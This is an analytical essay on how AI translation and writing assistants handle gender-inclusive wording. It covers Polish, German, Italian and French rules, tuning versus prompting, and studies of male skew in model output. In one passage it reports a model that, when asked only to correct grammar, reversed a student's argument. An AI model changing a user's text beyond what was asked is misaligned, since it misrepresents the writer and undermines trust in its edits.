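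All seven models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the study did not include a frontier model. Larger models are generally much better at following a page of rules, including a rule against paraphrasing. GPT-4.1 scored 89% in Piergentili's Italian rewriting test. That result is not directly comparable, because the language was different and the scoring more forgiving, but it makes it seem very unlikely that a large model would score near 3 in Polish.

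Tuned small models probably do outperform untuned ones. The lowest recall of any tuned version was 36.68 and the highest of any untuned version was 13.62, and alternative wordings are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The result is good evidence for tuning when an organisation runs its own small model and wants one house style, but it offers little evidence about whether a company that uses GPT or Claude should do the same. To find out, researchers could give a current frontier model the English system prompt and a few examples, and have Polish speakers judge the output, accepting any permitted form. They should also rate fluency and meaning, which Wróblewska and Żuk did not measure.

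### The failure in translation

English "students" must become a pair of masculine and feminine forms in Polish, unless the context requires otherwise. In one printed example, the rector of a university in Poznań gives awards to students, and the correct translation uses the feminine "rektorka" because the rector is a woman. In another, the word for the patients of a women's clinic must be feminine, though this rule overlooks that a transgender man could be a patient there too. No set of rewriting examples can supply facts such as the rector's gender, and the correct translation changes when the university appoints a man.

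Wróblewska and Żuk scored translations with BLEU (out of 100 here) and chrF, which compares short sequences of characters. The table gives both scores for Bielik-11B's translations from English into Polish.

| Bielik-11B | Request in Polish | Request in English |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 41.49 / 71.78 | 27.39 / 65.30 |
| Untuned, with examples | 38.63 / 68.78 | 33.19 / 68.11 |
| Untuned, with examples and English system prompt | 43.02 / 72.46 | 43.17 / 72.82 |
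| Tuned | 34.26 / 55.08 | 35.04 / 55.92 |
| Tuned, with English system prompt | 28.71 / 60.97 | 25.96 / 58.93 |

With examples in the prompt, the English system prompt added ten BLEU points for English requests and about four for Polish requests. Without examples, it lowered the BLEU score for Polish requests from 41.49 to 32.70. The rules seem to have helped mainly when the prompt also included examples of good translations.

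Tuning lowered chrF by 9 to 17 points. Wróblewska and Żuk attribute the drop to the small number of examples, which may have led the model to memorise narrow patterns and lose some of its earlier ability to translate. This explanation fits the results for Bielik-11B, but tuning on the same 1,728 examples raised the BLEU scores of five of the other six models in this direction. Most of those five started with much lower scores, so they had less translation ability to lose.

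In the other direction, from Polish to English, a pair of masculine and feminine forms becomes a single word such as "students". Tuning raised Bielik-11B's BLEU score on this task from 47.54 to 57.45 with English requests. But Mistral-Nemo, the best untuned model at this task, fell from 53.68 to 10.75 with Polish requests.

PolEval, a contest held later in 2025, used the same data. Czajka (2025), in *Lightweight IPIS Instruction Tuning of Bielik-7B for Gender-Inclusive Polish↔English Translation*, tuned the smaller Bielik-7B on the 1,728 examples and took third place with a BLEU score of 20.8, while the winner scored about 69.4. The rules allowed only open models, so a far better result was possible without a proprietary one, but it is not clear from the scores alone how the winner achieved it. Czajka trained for only two epochs and capped each translation at 256 tokens, which may have cut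 off longer passages.

Czajka's list of errors also shows how hard the choices are. The model wrote "ochrona konsumentów" (consumer protection) with a masculine noun where it should have used the asterisk. Elsewhere it used the asterisk for consumers, which Czajka counts as overuse because the adjective "konsumencka" (consumer) would have made it unnecessary. In other cases the model misplaced the asterisk within the word.

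### What each method costs

Most of the work in tuning is done by people. If an annotator needed two minutes for each of the 23,532 proofreading examples, writing them once would take about 784 hours, and IPIS had two annotators and a checker. Training needs little computing by comparison, and Czajka trained his model on a single graphics card. A system prompt takes experts days or weeks to write, although the Polish one drew on earlier linguistic research. The prompt also adds about a page of text to every request. Solved examples add more, and they did not fit into Bielik-7B's context window, so that model could not be tested with them.

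Prompts are much easier to update than tuned models, which matters in Polish because the norms have not settled. *Innowacyjne zapisy inkluzywne (na podstawie wybranych mediów społecznościowych) a poradniki równościowe* compares social media posts from 2018 to 2024 with equality guides and describes a lack of uniform patterns. If an organisation decides to drop the asterisk, it can delete a line from its prompt, but with a tuned model it has to change the training data and train again. A program could make some of those changes, since it can already expand "pracowni\*ków/czek" into two full words, but people would have to rewrite passages to replace pairs with neutral wording. Nobody has tested whether a new line in the prompt can correct a tuned model in Polish, and the poor scores of tuned models with a system prompt are not encouraging.

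Tuning also requires access to the weights, or a provider that offers training as a service, and the training applies to only one version of one model. Wróblewska and Żuk tuned Bielik-11B version 2.3, and FriendliAI's *Bielik-11B-v3.0-Instruct* already describes version 3.0. An organisation moving to the newer version can reuse the dataset but has to repeat the training. With prompting, it can reuse the old prompt and only has to test it again.

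Both methods are reversible if the developer plans for it. Removing the LoRA correction restores the original model, including any translation ability that the training damaged. If the developer has merged the correction into the weights, undoing it requires a copy of the original model. A prompt can change from one request to the next, but a user of a tuned model usually gets whatever style the developer chose. Czajka notes that inclusive forms remain socially contested and recommends letting users control how much inclusive wording they get and in which style. A developer could train several corrections and let users switch between them, but each style would need its own examples.

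## Official rules, text type and the user's own usage

A German sentence can be grammatically correct and natural but unsuitable for a particular text. "Bringt eure Freund\*innen mit!" (bring your friends!) suits the newsletter of a charity that always uses the gender star. In a letter from a Bavarian state school, the star would break a government rule. In an email from someone who never uses it, the star would make the message look as if someone else had written it. To choose a suitable form, a model needs information about who is sending the text, what kind of text it is and how the sender usually writes.

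### The German spelling council's position

The main authority on German spelling is a council that Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, South Tyrol and the German-speaking Community of Belgium support jointly. It proposes changes to the official rules, and governments then make them binding for schools and public administration, including the courts. The rules do not bind companies, charities or private individuals.

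In July 2023, the Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung (Council for German Orthography) decided not to recommend adding the gender star, colon, underscore or similar signs inside words to the official German spelling rules. It explained the decision that December in *Geschlechtergerechte Schreibung* (2023). The council supports the aim of gender-fair language but considers it a task for society and politics that spelling rules cannot solve. The Real Academia Española, by contrast, defends the masculine generic itself as inclusive.

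The council's criteria for gender-fair texts would also make a reasonable checklist for a model's output. Such texts should be factually correct, readable, easy to read aloud and legally unambiguous. They should let readers concentrate on the main points and not make written German harder to learn. They should also be machine-translatable as far as possible, because several German-speaking regions have more than one official language. This last criterion is probably a weaker objection to the star than it used to be, since a current model can generally recognise "Kolleg\*innen" as "colleagues", though it still has to choose an equivalent form when it translates into French or Italian.

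A revised version of the rules has been binding since 1 July 2024, with transition periods. According to the council's announcement, *Amtliche deutsche Rechtschreibung* (2024), the revised rules mention the signs but state that they are not part of the core of German orthography. The council argues that signs inside words make texts harder to understand, read aloud and translate, but the announcement cites no experiments on this. The council also acknowledges that people use the signs and plans to keep observing them. An instruction to follow official German spelling therefore excludes the star for now, but that could change.

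### What Bavaria's rule covers

Bavaria went further in March 2024, when its state government, the Bayerische Staatsregierung (2024), prohibited state authorities from using spellings that mark several genders with a sign inside the word, such as the star, colon, underscore or raised dot. It added the ban to the authorities' rules of procedure, the *Allgemeine Geschäftsordnung für die Behörden des Freistaates Bayern* (2000), with effect from 1 April. The ban is still in the current text, which the government last amended in April 2026.

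The prohibition binds all Bavarian state authorities and covers official correspondence and the language of laws and regulations. The rules of procedure are only a recommendation for municipalities, districts and other public corporations. They do not apply to letters from citizens to an authority, or to anything companies and private individuals write to each other.

The state's interior ministry (Bayerisches Innenministerium, 2024) announced the change in the press release *Herrmann*, whose full headline describes it as a ban on "Gendersprache" (gendered language), though the rule is much narrower. In the release, interior minister Joachim Herrmann recommends pairs and neutral wording for laws and regulations, as long as the result isn't artificial and doesn't try to educate people through language.

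A system prompt based on the headline, such as "Do not use gendered language", could make a model shorten "Bürgerinnen und Bürger" to "Bürger", a change the government did not ask for. A better instruction would be "Do not put a star, colon, underscore or raised dot inside a word to mark gender. Use pairs or neutral nouns." A simple program can check the first sentence of this instruction by searching for these signs between letters, but whether a phrase sounds artificial is a matter of judgement.

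Herrmann added that the ban applies whatever the spelling council decides in future. At present, the instructions "follow the official spelling rules" and "avoid signs inside words" produce the same text. If the council ever accepted the star, only the second instruction would still be right for a Bavarian authority.

Under the Bavarian rules, the employees who handle a case are generally responsible for the form of the documents they produce, and they may use only software that their office has approved. A clerk who sends out a model's "Antragsteller\*innen" (applicants) has therefore personally broken the rule against such forms. An office that approves an assistant has good reason to put that rule in the system prompt, so that compliance doesn't depend on each clerk catching the error.

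The same rules could also lead a model to assume a clerk's gender. In the letterhead, "Frau" (Ms), "Herr" (Mr) or a first name should come before the clerk's surname. A model given only "K. Maier" would have to guess between "Frau" and "Herr", so it should request the first name or leave a gap.

The prohibition disadvantages people who are neither women nor men, because it rules out the forms meant to mark them explicitly. A Bavarian authority that wants to include them has to find neutral wording.

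### Letters and worksheets in Bavarian schools

The state's education ministry wrote to all schools on the day of the cabinet's decision. *Regelungen zur geschlechtergerechten Schreibung in Schule und Unterricht* (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Unterricht und Kultus, 2024) recommends "Lehrerin" for an individual female teacher, pairs such as "Schülerinnen und Schüler" (pupils) and neutral words such as "Jugendliche" (young people). It also allows the masculine generic "in suitable contexts", without defining those contexts.

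The rules depend on both the text and the type of school:

| Text | State school | Municipal or private school |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to parents, annual report, website | No signs inside words | The ministry recommends the same |
| Worksheet or test written by a teacher | Official spelling rules | Official spelling rules |
| Pupil's answer in a written test | The teacher marks the sign as a deviation, but it does not affect the grade | The same |

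A teacher at a private school may therefore use the star in a letter to parents but not in a worksheet, while a colleague at a state school may not use it in either. The system prompt "You are an assistant for Bavarian teachers" is too vague to distinguish these cases. The third row matters for a model that grades tests, which should mark "Schüler\*innen" in a pupil's essay but deduct nothing for it. A general instruction to penalise spelling mistakes would produce the wrong grade.

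### Different rules elsewhere in Germany

Hesse's rule for official correspondence, quoted by the teachers' union GEW Hessen (2024), also excludes the capital I in words like "SchülerInnen". The preferred form is a pair with the feminine first. "Schüler und Schülerinnen" would satisfy the Bavarian rule but goes against Hesse's because the masculine form comes first.

Federal ministries have no common practice on gender-inclusive language. On 3 December 2026, *Ministerien handhaben Gendersprache sehr unterschiedlich* (2026) reported a *Der Spiegel* survey in which only the Foreign Office had a strictly monitored ban. Agnieszka Brugger, a senior Green member of parliament, has criticized the monitoring.

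News reports differ on what the Foreign Office has banned. *Grünen-Politikerin kritisiert Wadephuls Gender-Verbot* (2026), a report on Brugger's criticism, describes a ban on special signs. *Přestaňte genderovat a řešte válku na Ukrajině, nařídil šéf německé diplomacie zaměstnancům*, from the Czech news site Novinky (2026), describes an order to stop naming people in both the masculine and the feminine form in internal communication and documents. Staff can still write "Kolleginnen und Kollegen" under the first version but not under the second. The German report is more likely to be exact, since a foreign one could easily have simplified the order. Even so, anyone who writes a system prompt for the ministry should work from the order itself.

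Such bans may also conflict with anti-discrimination law. *Rechtliche Einschätzung staatlicher "Genderverbote"* (2024) considers it problematic to prohibit the star, colon or underscore in public administration, schools, universities or public broadcasting. The argument starts from the German constitution, which obliges public bodies to carry out their tasks without discrimination. This is a legal assessment, not a court ruling, and Bavaria has kept its rule. An assistant for a Bavarian authority should follow the rule but mention the objection if a user asks whether the rule is lawful.

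### Conventions that no law requires

The spelling council has observed that universities increasingly use signs inside words, and describes their right to depart from official spelling as disputed. It also reminds universities that they train the teachers who have to teach the official rules. In April 2024 Bavaria's science ministry (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Wissenschaft und Kunst, 2024) wrote to all state universities about the ban in *Änderung der AGO*.

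Social pressure in academic life can work the other way. Kovács (2026), in *Gendergerechtes Deutsch*, writes that if he omits gender-inclusive forms in a lecture, or uses them incorrectly, someone in the audience will probably ask him to justify it, but he doesn't expect to have to justify using them. That is one lecturer's experience, but he also gives an example from publishing. The eighth edition of a management handbook, from 2020, was titled *Führung von Mitarbeitern* (leading employees), with a masculine generic. The ninth edition, from 2025, added the feminine form to make the title *Führung von Mitarbeitern und Mitarbeiterinnen*, although the book's focus had not changed.

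A lecturer at a Bavarian state university may therefore need two styles on the same day. An official letter about an examination can't contain a gender star, but the audience at a lecture may expect inclusive forms. A model that learned to use the star from the lecturer's slides and then used it in the letter would break the rule.

The kind of text also affects how far a writer can depart from standard grammar. Piergentili suggests that institutions may need wording that follows established guidelines, while new forms that make non-binary people visible may be welcome in community spaces. In Italian, a neutral phrase would suit a public notice, and an ending with an asterisk or a schwa (ə) might suit an LGBTQ group's invitation. An assistant needs to be able to produce both to serve both groups well.

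It is also hard to predict how conventions will change. Kovács compares the present debate with the work of 17th-century language societies, which coined German replacements for foreign words. "Anschrift" (address) survived, but "Tageleuchter" (roughly "day-lighter") never replaced "Fenster" (window). He thinks speakers tend to keep the forms that take less effort. If that is right, pairs and neutral nouns are more likely to last than the more elaborate singular star forms, but an organisation would still be wise to review the list of forms in its prompt every year or so.

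### One invitation in three German texts

Suppose three people each ask an assistant to write a German invitation to a summer party that says guests can bring friends. German has no common neutral noun for "friends", so the assistant has to choose which form to use.

| Text | Suitable wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to parents from a Bavarian state school | "Ihre Kinder können Freundinnen und Freunde mitbringen." (Your children can bring friends.) | The state prohibits signs inside words, and the ministry recommends pairs |
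| Newsletter of a Berlin charity that uses the star | "Bringt eure Freund\*innen mit!" | The charity's own style decides |
| Private email from someone who writes "Freunde" | "Bring gern deine Freunde mit!" (Feel free to bring your friends!) | The writer's own usage decides |

For the school, the pair is safe but leaves out friends who are neither girls nor boys. "Ihre Kinder können gern jemanden mitbringen" (your children are welcome to bring someone) would include them and is also allowed, but it no longer mentions friends and suggests a single guest. The assistant could offer it as an alternative.

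Even if the teacher's request contains "Kolleg\*innen", the letter should use the pair. The teacher's habit is a good guide for a message to a friend, but it can't override a rule that binds the school. A short note with the draft, such as "I used pairs because Bavarian state schools may not use the star in letters to parents", would prevent the teacher from putting the star back by mistake.

The charity is free to choose because it is neither a school nor a public authority. If the assistant has no earlier issue to copy from, it can reasonably use a pair in the first draft and ask whether the charity prefers the star. A charity for blind people might avoid signs like the star after trying them with the screen readers its members use. If the newsletter also advertises a paid job, the law on job advertisements applies to that part.

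If the writer of the private email asks the assistant to correct the spelling, it should leave "Freunde" alone, because the word is correct German and the writer didn't ask for a different style. If the writer asks it to write the email from scratch and it doesn't know the writer's habits, it can write "Bring gern mit, wen du magst!" (bring whoever you like!), which is natural and contains no gendered noun.

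The revised German guardrail in the Microsoft study would work less well in this case, because it allows only pairs and neutral nouns for people who don't use the star. Applied strictly, it would change "deine Freunde" to "deine Freundinnen und Freunde", which sounds formal between friends. Keeping "Freunde" also has a drawback, because readers tend to think of men when they read a masculine generic. In a personal message, the writer should decide, whereas a school or charity writes on behalf of many people.

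### What three employees wanted from a writing tool

An assistant can also mark a phrase and suggest alternatives, leaving the choice to the writer. Piergentili studied this option with Piazza Copernico, an Italian e-learning company working with him on a tool for gender-neutral writing. He sent written questionnaires to a manager, a software developer and a content designer who writes the company's learning materials, and they answered separately.

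All three wanted the tool to flag problematic passages and suggest alternatives rather than rewrite text automatically. The developer thought that flags alone would not help people who don't know the guidelines, and that automatic changes would feel invasive. The content designer compared the ideal tool to driver-assistance systems, which help without taking control, and wanted the author to make the final decision.

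The developer also wanted the tool to explain each suggestion. With explanations, writers would not have to trust the model blindly, and less experienced colleagues would learn how inclusive writing works. In German, explanations could also distinguish legal requirements from preferences. For example, a clerk who is told "The rules for Bavarian authorities prohibit this sign" has much less freedom than one who is told "Some readers find this form hard to read".

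When asked about clients with different attitudes to inclusive language, the manager suggested sharing the prompts with the relevant diversity and inclusion offices so that the tool could follow their guidelines. The developer wanted to be able to change both the prompts and the model's weights because inclusive writing varies by sector, audience and language. The developer also hoped that colleagues without technical training could eventually edit the prompts through a simple interface.

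The employees also chose expected benefits and risks from a list:

| | Manager | Developer | Content designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Less risk of publishing non-inclusive text, training for new writers, better perceived quality | More uniform style | More uniform style, less risk of publishing non-inclusive text |
| Risks | Unnoticed bad rewrites, errors from inexperience, worse perceived quality | None | Unnoticed bad rewrites |

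Nobody expected the tool to save time, although that was an option. Nobody feared that it would complicate their work or make everyone's writing sound the same. The content designer had written a guide to inclusive practice before the project began, so the tool would add to this writer's existing habit.

Piergentili derives four design principles from these answers and his experiments. A tool should explain its suggestions, work inside the programs people already use, leave decisions to the writer, and run on the organisation's own computers with settings that staff can change. The last principle is partly meant to protect privacy. The company uses commercial models such as GPT and Claude for creative projects without sensitive data, but prefers a local model when privacy is a concern.

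He calls the employees' agreement robust guidance for future systems, which is too strong a claim to base on three people at one company that had chosen to take part in the project. The first question also listed flagging, suggesting and intervening directly as the options, with Microsoft Word and Grammarly as familiar examples of the first two. The preference is plausible, but people who rarely write or who just want a finished letter may not share it.

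Suggestions can also annoy people. When Google Docs introduced prompts for more inclusive wording, many users objected, and critics considered the suggestions unwarranted or too broad. Even a tool that leaves the decision to the writer can evidently interrupt too often.

How often it interrupts without cause depends on how well it recognises gendered text. Piergentili tested this on 1,900 Italian sentences: 750 with gendered wording for people, 750 with neutral wording and 400 that didn't mention people. He compared a small classifier, a program that only sorts sentences into categories, with Qwen3 32B, an open language model nearly 300 times its size. The counts below are calculated from his accuracy figures.

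| | Classifier | Qwen3 32B, two categories | Qwen3 32B, three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered sentences missed, out of 750 | 175 | 158 | 139 |
| Other sentences wrongly flagged, out of 1,150 | 99 | 198 | 185 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.6% | 81.3% | 83.0% |

For the results in the last column, Qwen's prompt included a separate category for sentences without people, which helped it find more of the gendered sentences. The classifier raised about half as many false alarms as Qwen and is small enough to run on a company's own computers. But adding the third category to Qwen took only a change to the prompt, while the classifier would need new training data.

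About 85% of the classifier's flags were right in this test, where 40% of the sentences were gendered. The share may be much lower in ordinary documents. If it were 10%, the classifier would correctly flag about 77 of every 1,000 sentences and wrongly flag between 45 and 95, depending on how many of the non-gendered sentences mention people. Roughly half of its flags would then be wrong. Writers at Piazza Copernico could dismiss these flags, but the writers would have a good reason to switch the tool off.

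## One global rule, local rules or the user's choice

A writing tool can leave each choice to the writer, but its developer still has to decide what the model does when nobody has expressed a preference. There are four possible policies:

- Under a global rule, the model gets one instruction for every language: use wording that shows no gender, for everyone.
- Under local rules, it gets a separate instruction for each language or country, based on the grammar and norms there.
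- Under the user's choice, it copies the usage of the person or company it writes for.
- Under no steering, the developer adds no instructions or training about gendered wording, and the model keeps to established grammar and spelling.

Three invented cases show how the policies differ. An English report mentions a doctor whose gender nobody has stated. A German manager who writes "Mitarbeiter\*innen" (employees) asks for an email to all staff. A journalist in Quebec asks for a French profile of Camille, who is nonbinary and uses the neopronoun "iel", although the journalist's notes use "il" (he). Sitaram and colleagues list Quebec's language office among the authorities that discourage gender-neutral alternatives.

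| Policy | The doctor | The employees | Camille |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global rule | "they" | "Mitarbeitende" | "iel", or only the name |
| Local rules | "they" | "Mitarbeiterinnen und Mitarbeiter", if the rule follows official spelling | The name, and nouns with one form for everyone, such as "artiste" |
| User's choice | No usage to copy | "Mitarbeiter\*innen" | "il" |
| No steering | Often "he" | "Mitarbeiter" | "il" or "elle" (she) |

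### Arguments for a global rule

A global rule is meant to give everyone the same protection, on the view that misgendering wrongs people in any language. The philosophy paper *He/She/They/Ze* argues that a politician wronged Catherine McGregor, a transgender woman and senior Australian officer, by publicly calling her "he". It gives four reasons: the remark expressed disrespect, implied that others could deny her things such as access to women's spaces, made her conduct harder to interpret, and strengthened the beliefs behind these harms. The paper argues that enough of these reasons also apply to calling a nonbinary person "he" or "she" to make that wrong too.

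It can be argued that the harms of a pronoun arise from psychological and social facts, so a person's chromosomes don't decide whether it is harmful. This reasoning doesn't depend on English, and it responds to a possible objection that everyone is either a man or a woman and that an accurate pronoun cannot be wrong.

Supporters of the rule also need to show that equal treatment requires neutral wording for everyone, including people who use "she" or "he". *He/She/They/Ze* defends this for English pronouns. It argues that one shared pronoun for all nonbinary people would treat them differently from women and men, while a separate pronoun for each identity would make mistakes inevitable. It also argues that gendered pronouns force some people to either disclose their gender identity or deceive others.

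Critics reply that being called "she" can matter a great deal to a transgender woman. Hernandez and Crowley, in *How to Do Things with Gendered Words*, object that philosophers have focused too much on how gendered language harms trans people. Saguy, Williams and colleagues, in *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually*, answer such criticism with an example from airport security. An officer thanked the other passengers with "sir" or "ma'am" but said only "thank you" to a gender-nonconforming person, who found this stigmatising. They argue that the harm came from being singled out, and that the officer should have said "thank you" to everyone.

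That is a good reply for an officer who speaks to all the passengers, but a language model writes only some of the texts about people. If it calls Anna "they" while her colleagues and newspapers call other women "she", she can still feel singled out. Saguy and colleagues accept that a trans woman may want "she" as long as other women are called "she", and describe "they" for everyone as a long-term goal. Their argument supports "they" as a default today, but not as a replacement for Anna's stated pronoun.

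A global rule must also work in every language. *He/She/They/Ze* leaves open whether one can, and notes that dropping "he" and "she" from English would be much less drastic than removing grammatical gender from Portuguese. A supporter of a global rule could keep the same aim in every language and let the wording vary, but then the model would no longer have a single rule for wording.

Finally, a single rule is easier to test because every language has the same pass mark. Each language still needs its own tests, since a model can follow a rule in English and break it in Hindi, but the results would be comparable, which is harder to achieve with 42 different rules.

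### Arguments for local rules

The first argument for local rules is grammar, since an instruction that suits English can produce unnatural Polish. Even if grammar affects only how a model reaches the goal, as a supporter of a global rule could argue, users still get bad sentences when the instruction ignores it.

Readers' acceptance of gender-fair wording also matters, because those who dislike it may think less of the person or proposal it describes. Readers in different countries might judge the same strategy differently, so *Capturing socially motivated linguistic change* (Formanowicz, Cisłak and colleagues, 2015) compared Austria, where such wording was well established, with Poland, where it was fairly new.

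Local rules can go out of date because acceptance can change quickly. When the Swedish neopronoun "hen" became widely known in 2012, the country's language council advised against it. The council allowed it with caution in 2013 and added it to its guidelines for public authorities in 2014, so a rule based on the 2012 advice would soon have been outdated. *Introducing a gender-neutral pronoun in a natural gender language* (Gustafsson Sendén, Bäck and Lindqvist, 2015) surveyed 686 people between 2012 and 2015. Most were negative about the word at first, but by 2014 attitudes had become significantly more positive. Use also grew, but by less. Some of the change may be due to who took part, since the samples included travellers at Stockholm's main station, students in Lund and internet volunteers. Still, time remained one of the strongest predictors of attitudes after the researchers controlled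 for other factors. A more recent review, *Beyond She and He*, describes "hen" as widely accepted.

Developers can deal with this by reviewing local rules regularly. The Swedish example also partly supports local rules, because Swedish speakers brought about the change themselves. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns* traces the breakthrough to a children's book and a newspaper article in which the book's publishers and a linguist argued for the word.

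Respect for speakers is another reason. Sitaram and colleagues argue that developers should work with the intended audience rather than impose constructions from one language or culture on another. They note that some opponents of neutral wording see it as Western imperialism. But an audience also includes people whom its usual wording leaves out. Consulting them too is reasonable, though it doesn't settle what to do when they disagree with the majority.

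### Arguments for the user's choice

An email goes out under its sender's name, so the sender should decide how it sounds, but a model's edits can easily override that choice. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021. Even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections, the models changed the meaning. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars. Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the point. A model that turns "Freunde" into "Freundinnen und Freunde" during a spelling check also makes a change the writer didn't ask for, though a less serious one.

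People are entitled to use a masculine generic, even if it may be a habit rather than a choice. An assistant can mention an alternative without making the change.

The policy also works only if the model can tell what the user wants. In the doctor's case, it has nothing to copy. It could ask or offer a setting, but asking before every short text would be tiresome, and many people never open the settings. The model therefore needs a default that does not depend on the user's choice.

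The weakest assumption behind leaving the choice to the user is that the wording mainly concerns the user. "Il" in the profile misrepresents Camille, who has no say in the journalist's conversation with the model. A defender might reply that writers are responsible for their own texts, and that a novelist may need a character who misgenders someone. That justifies following the user in fiction, but not in a profile that readers will take as fact.

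### Arguments for no steering

Opponents of steering point out that people disagree about language reform. *He, (S)he/She, and They* (2021) describes how reform movements rest on particular beliefs about gender and the power of language. A developer that instructs its model to use reformed language acts on those beliefs, even if many users reject them.

A user who asks for a letter can reasonably expect ordinary language. The obvious objection is that keeping the masculine generic also reflects beliefs about gender and language. A post on the Blog of the APA (2018) goes further with a debunking argument against the feeling that English should keep its gendered terms, explaining that feeling in a way meant to make it less trustworthy. But even if the feeling is unreliable, it doesn't follow that a technology company should lead the reform.

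The policy also requires established usage to clearly favor one form, and often it doesn't. Standard German allows both "Mitarbeiter" and "Mitarbeiterinnen und Mitarbeiter", and English speakers use both "he or she" and "they". The model could choose the most common form, which would be predictable. But if it calls an unknown doctor "he", it makes an unsupported claim about that person's gender, which respect for ordinary language does not justify.

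Finally, Wróblewska and Żuk reject supporters' assumption that a developer who does nothing has no influence on the language. They warn that models with a masculine bias could slow or even stop the shift to inclusive language.

### Whether model defaults influence how people write

That can happen only if models repeat masculine forms, people read a lot of model text, and this reading affects their own writing.

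The first two conditions seem to hold. In French, the models that Doyen and Todirascu tested often used masculine generics and seldom used alternatives. As for scale, Abdulhai and colleagues cite figures of more than a billion weekly users. They also cite an analysis which found that language models wrote or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews at a major AI conference.

The evidence on readers' own writing is less direct. In *Just Reading?*, Köser, Kuhn and Sczesny (2014) gave German speakers texts with gender-fair wording, with masculine generics or without nouns for people. Women used more gender-fair forms after reading the gender-fair text than after reading the others. Men did so only after being made aware of the forms. Readers who mostly see masculine generics could therefore miss examples that some of them would copy. But these experiments were short-term and took place before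 chatbots were widely used.

Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, asked 414 people to write short English stories, some with next-word suggestions from a model, like those on a phone keyboard. Without suggestions, the stories had 6.3 male doctors for every female one. Suggesting a female doctor lowered the ratio to 1.2. Suggesting a male doctor did not change it significantly (7.6), probably because people were already writing stereotyped stories.

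People were also more likely to reject suggestions that went against stereotypes. Baumler and Daumé estimate that a model would have to suggest a female detective in about 52% of stories for 26% of the finished stories to have one, matching the share of women among American detectives. The experiment partly supports both sides, because an ordinary default added little bias but left in place a bias that different suggestions could have reduced. The researchers did not test whether people wrote differently afterwards.

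In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) looked for lasting effects in unscripted speech by comparing about 22 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Of 20 words that language models overuse, 14 became more frequent, five of them significantly, while "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. "Surpass" rose from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words. Synonyms of the 20 words showed no clear trend overall. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change. None of the 20 words concerns gender.

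*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how such an influence could reinforce itself as models and people learn from each other and views become more alike. In real chats, the range of concepts narrowed when new model versions came out, which partly supports the hypothesis. That study was not about gendered wording either.

These studies make it plausible that defaults influence language, but none measured whether a model's masculine generics affect what people later write. If an unsteered model can slow a reform among a billion users, a steered one can speed it up, including among people who never agreed to it. This possible influence weakens the claim that leaving a model unsteered is neutral, but it doesn't show which default is right.

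### Gender patterns in four countries

Another assumption behind not steering models is that an unsteered model will reflect the society around it. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on the related question of whether models portray the people doing various jobs and household tasks as men or women.

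They first asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who most often performs each of 22 roles in their country. The answers ran from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). Some answers differed greatly between countries. For example, Americans strongly associated secretaries with women, while Indians associated them with men. Where official job statistics existed, the survey matched them very closely for the United States and for formal occupations in India.

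The researchers then asked eight models the survey question directly and also asked them for a script or other media text about, for example, "an Indian person" working as a doctor, without mentioning gender. The direct answers of the five general models, including GPT-5.1, had an average correlation of 0.81 with the survey. The stories had more male protagonists. The table shows the male share in percent, but the figures for the direct answers are converted from the five-point scale, so the comparison is rough.

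| Language of the prompt | Country | Direct answers | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | India | 50.5 | 84.4 |
| Yoruba | Nigeria | 39.1 | 71.9 |
| Swahili | Kenya | 46.6 | 62.4 |
| Hausa | Nigeria | 40.8 | 50.3 |
| English | India | 46.6 | 51.3 |
| English | Kenya | 44.9 | 51.3 |
| English | Nigeria | 43.0 | 51.3 |
| English | United States | 41.1 | 51.3 |

A developer who tested only in English would have missed most of the problem. Most characters in the Yoruba stories were men even though Yoruba pronouns do not show gender, so genderless grammar evidently doesn't prevent this imbalance. The English figure is identical for all four countries, which is unlikely to be a coincidence and may mean that the researchers did not separate the English stories by nationality.

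On average, the stories were 0.72 points closer to the male end of the scale than the direct answers. The published counts suggest that this average leaves out the English stories, so it probably overstates the shift across all the stories. The shift varied by role. In the general models, the male share for cooks rose from 16% to 79%, although a faulty Yoruba translation confused "cook" with "police officer". For legislators and doctors, the stories had more women than the direct answers implied.

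Three of the eight models were each tuned for one of the countries, with very different results. N-ATLaS, for Nigeria, shifted towards men by 0.75 points, about the average. Sarvam-M, for India, shifted by 0.26, which was not significant. UlizaLlama3, for Kenya, shifted by 0.26 towards women, a borderline result. It has the same base model as N-ATLaS, but its developers trained it on conversations that came mostly from pregnant women and new mothers. A locally tuned model can therefore reflect only the local people in its training data, and may not reflect even those people well. In *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), Indian regional models matched American culture more closely than Indian culture.

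When Kazemi and colleagues asked the models for balanced representation, or told them not to default to a male protagonist, every model except UlizaLlama3 overshot towards women. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and −0.09 with the second. Asking the models to match the country's real demographics avoided the overshoot but did not reliably improve the results. The study did not test an unrelated instruction for comparison, so part of the change could come from adding any instruction at all.

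The correlation measures success only if the survey is the right target. A model that gave every role equal numbers of women and men would have no correlation with the survey, and many people would consider that model fair. Kazemi and colleagues point out that a model that matches the survey repeats patterns the country may be trying to change, while a balanced model imposes its developers' values. They leave the decision to deployers, policymakers and the communities affected.

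### Whose view counts as local

The survey also shows how hard it is to find the local view. It recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, so they were probably younger, more urban and more educated than average. Only 47 people answered in Hausa, 23% of them women, and the American sample had 30 people. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) warns more generally that national averages can hide the views of minorities within a country.

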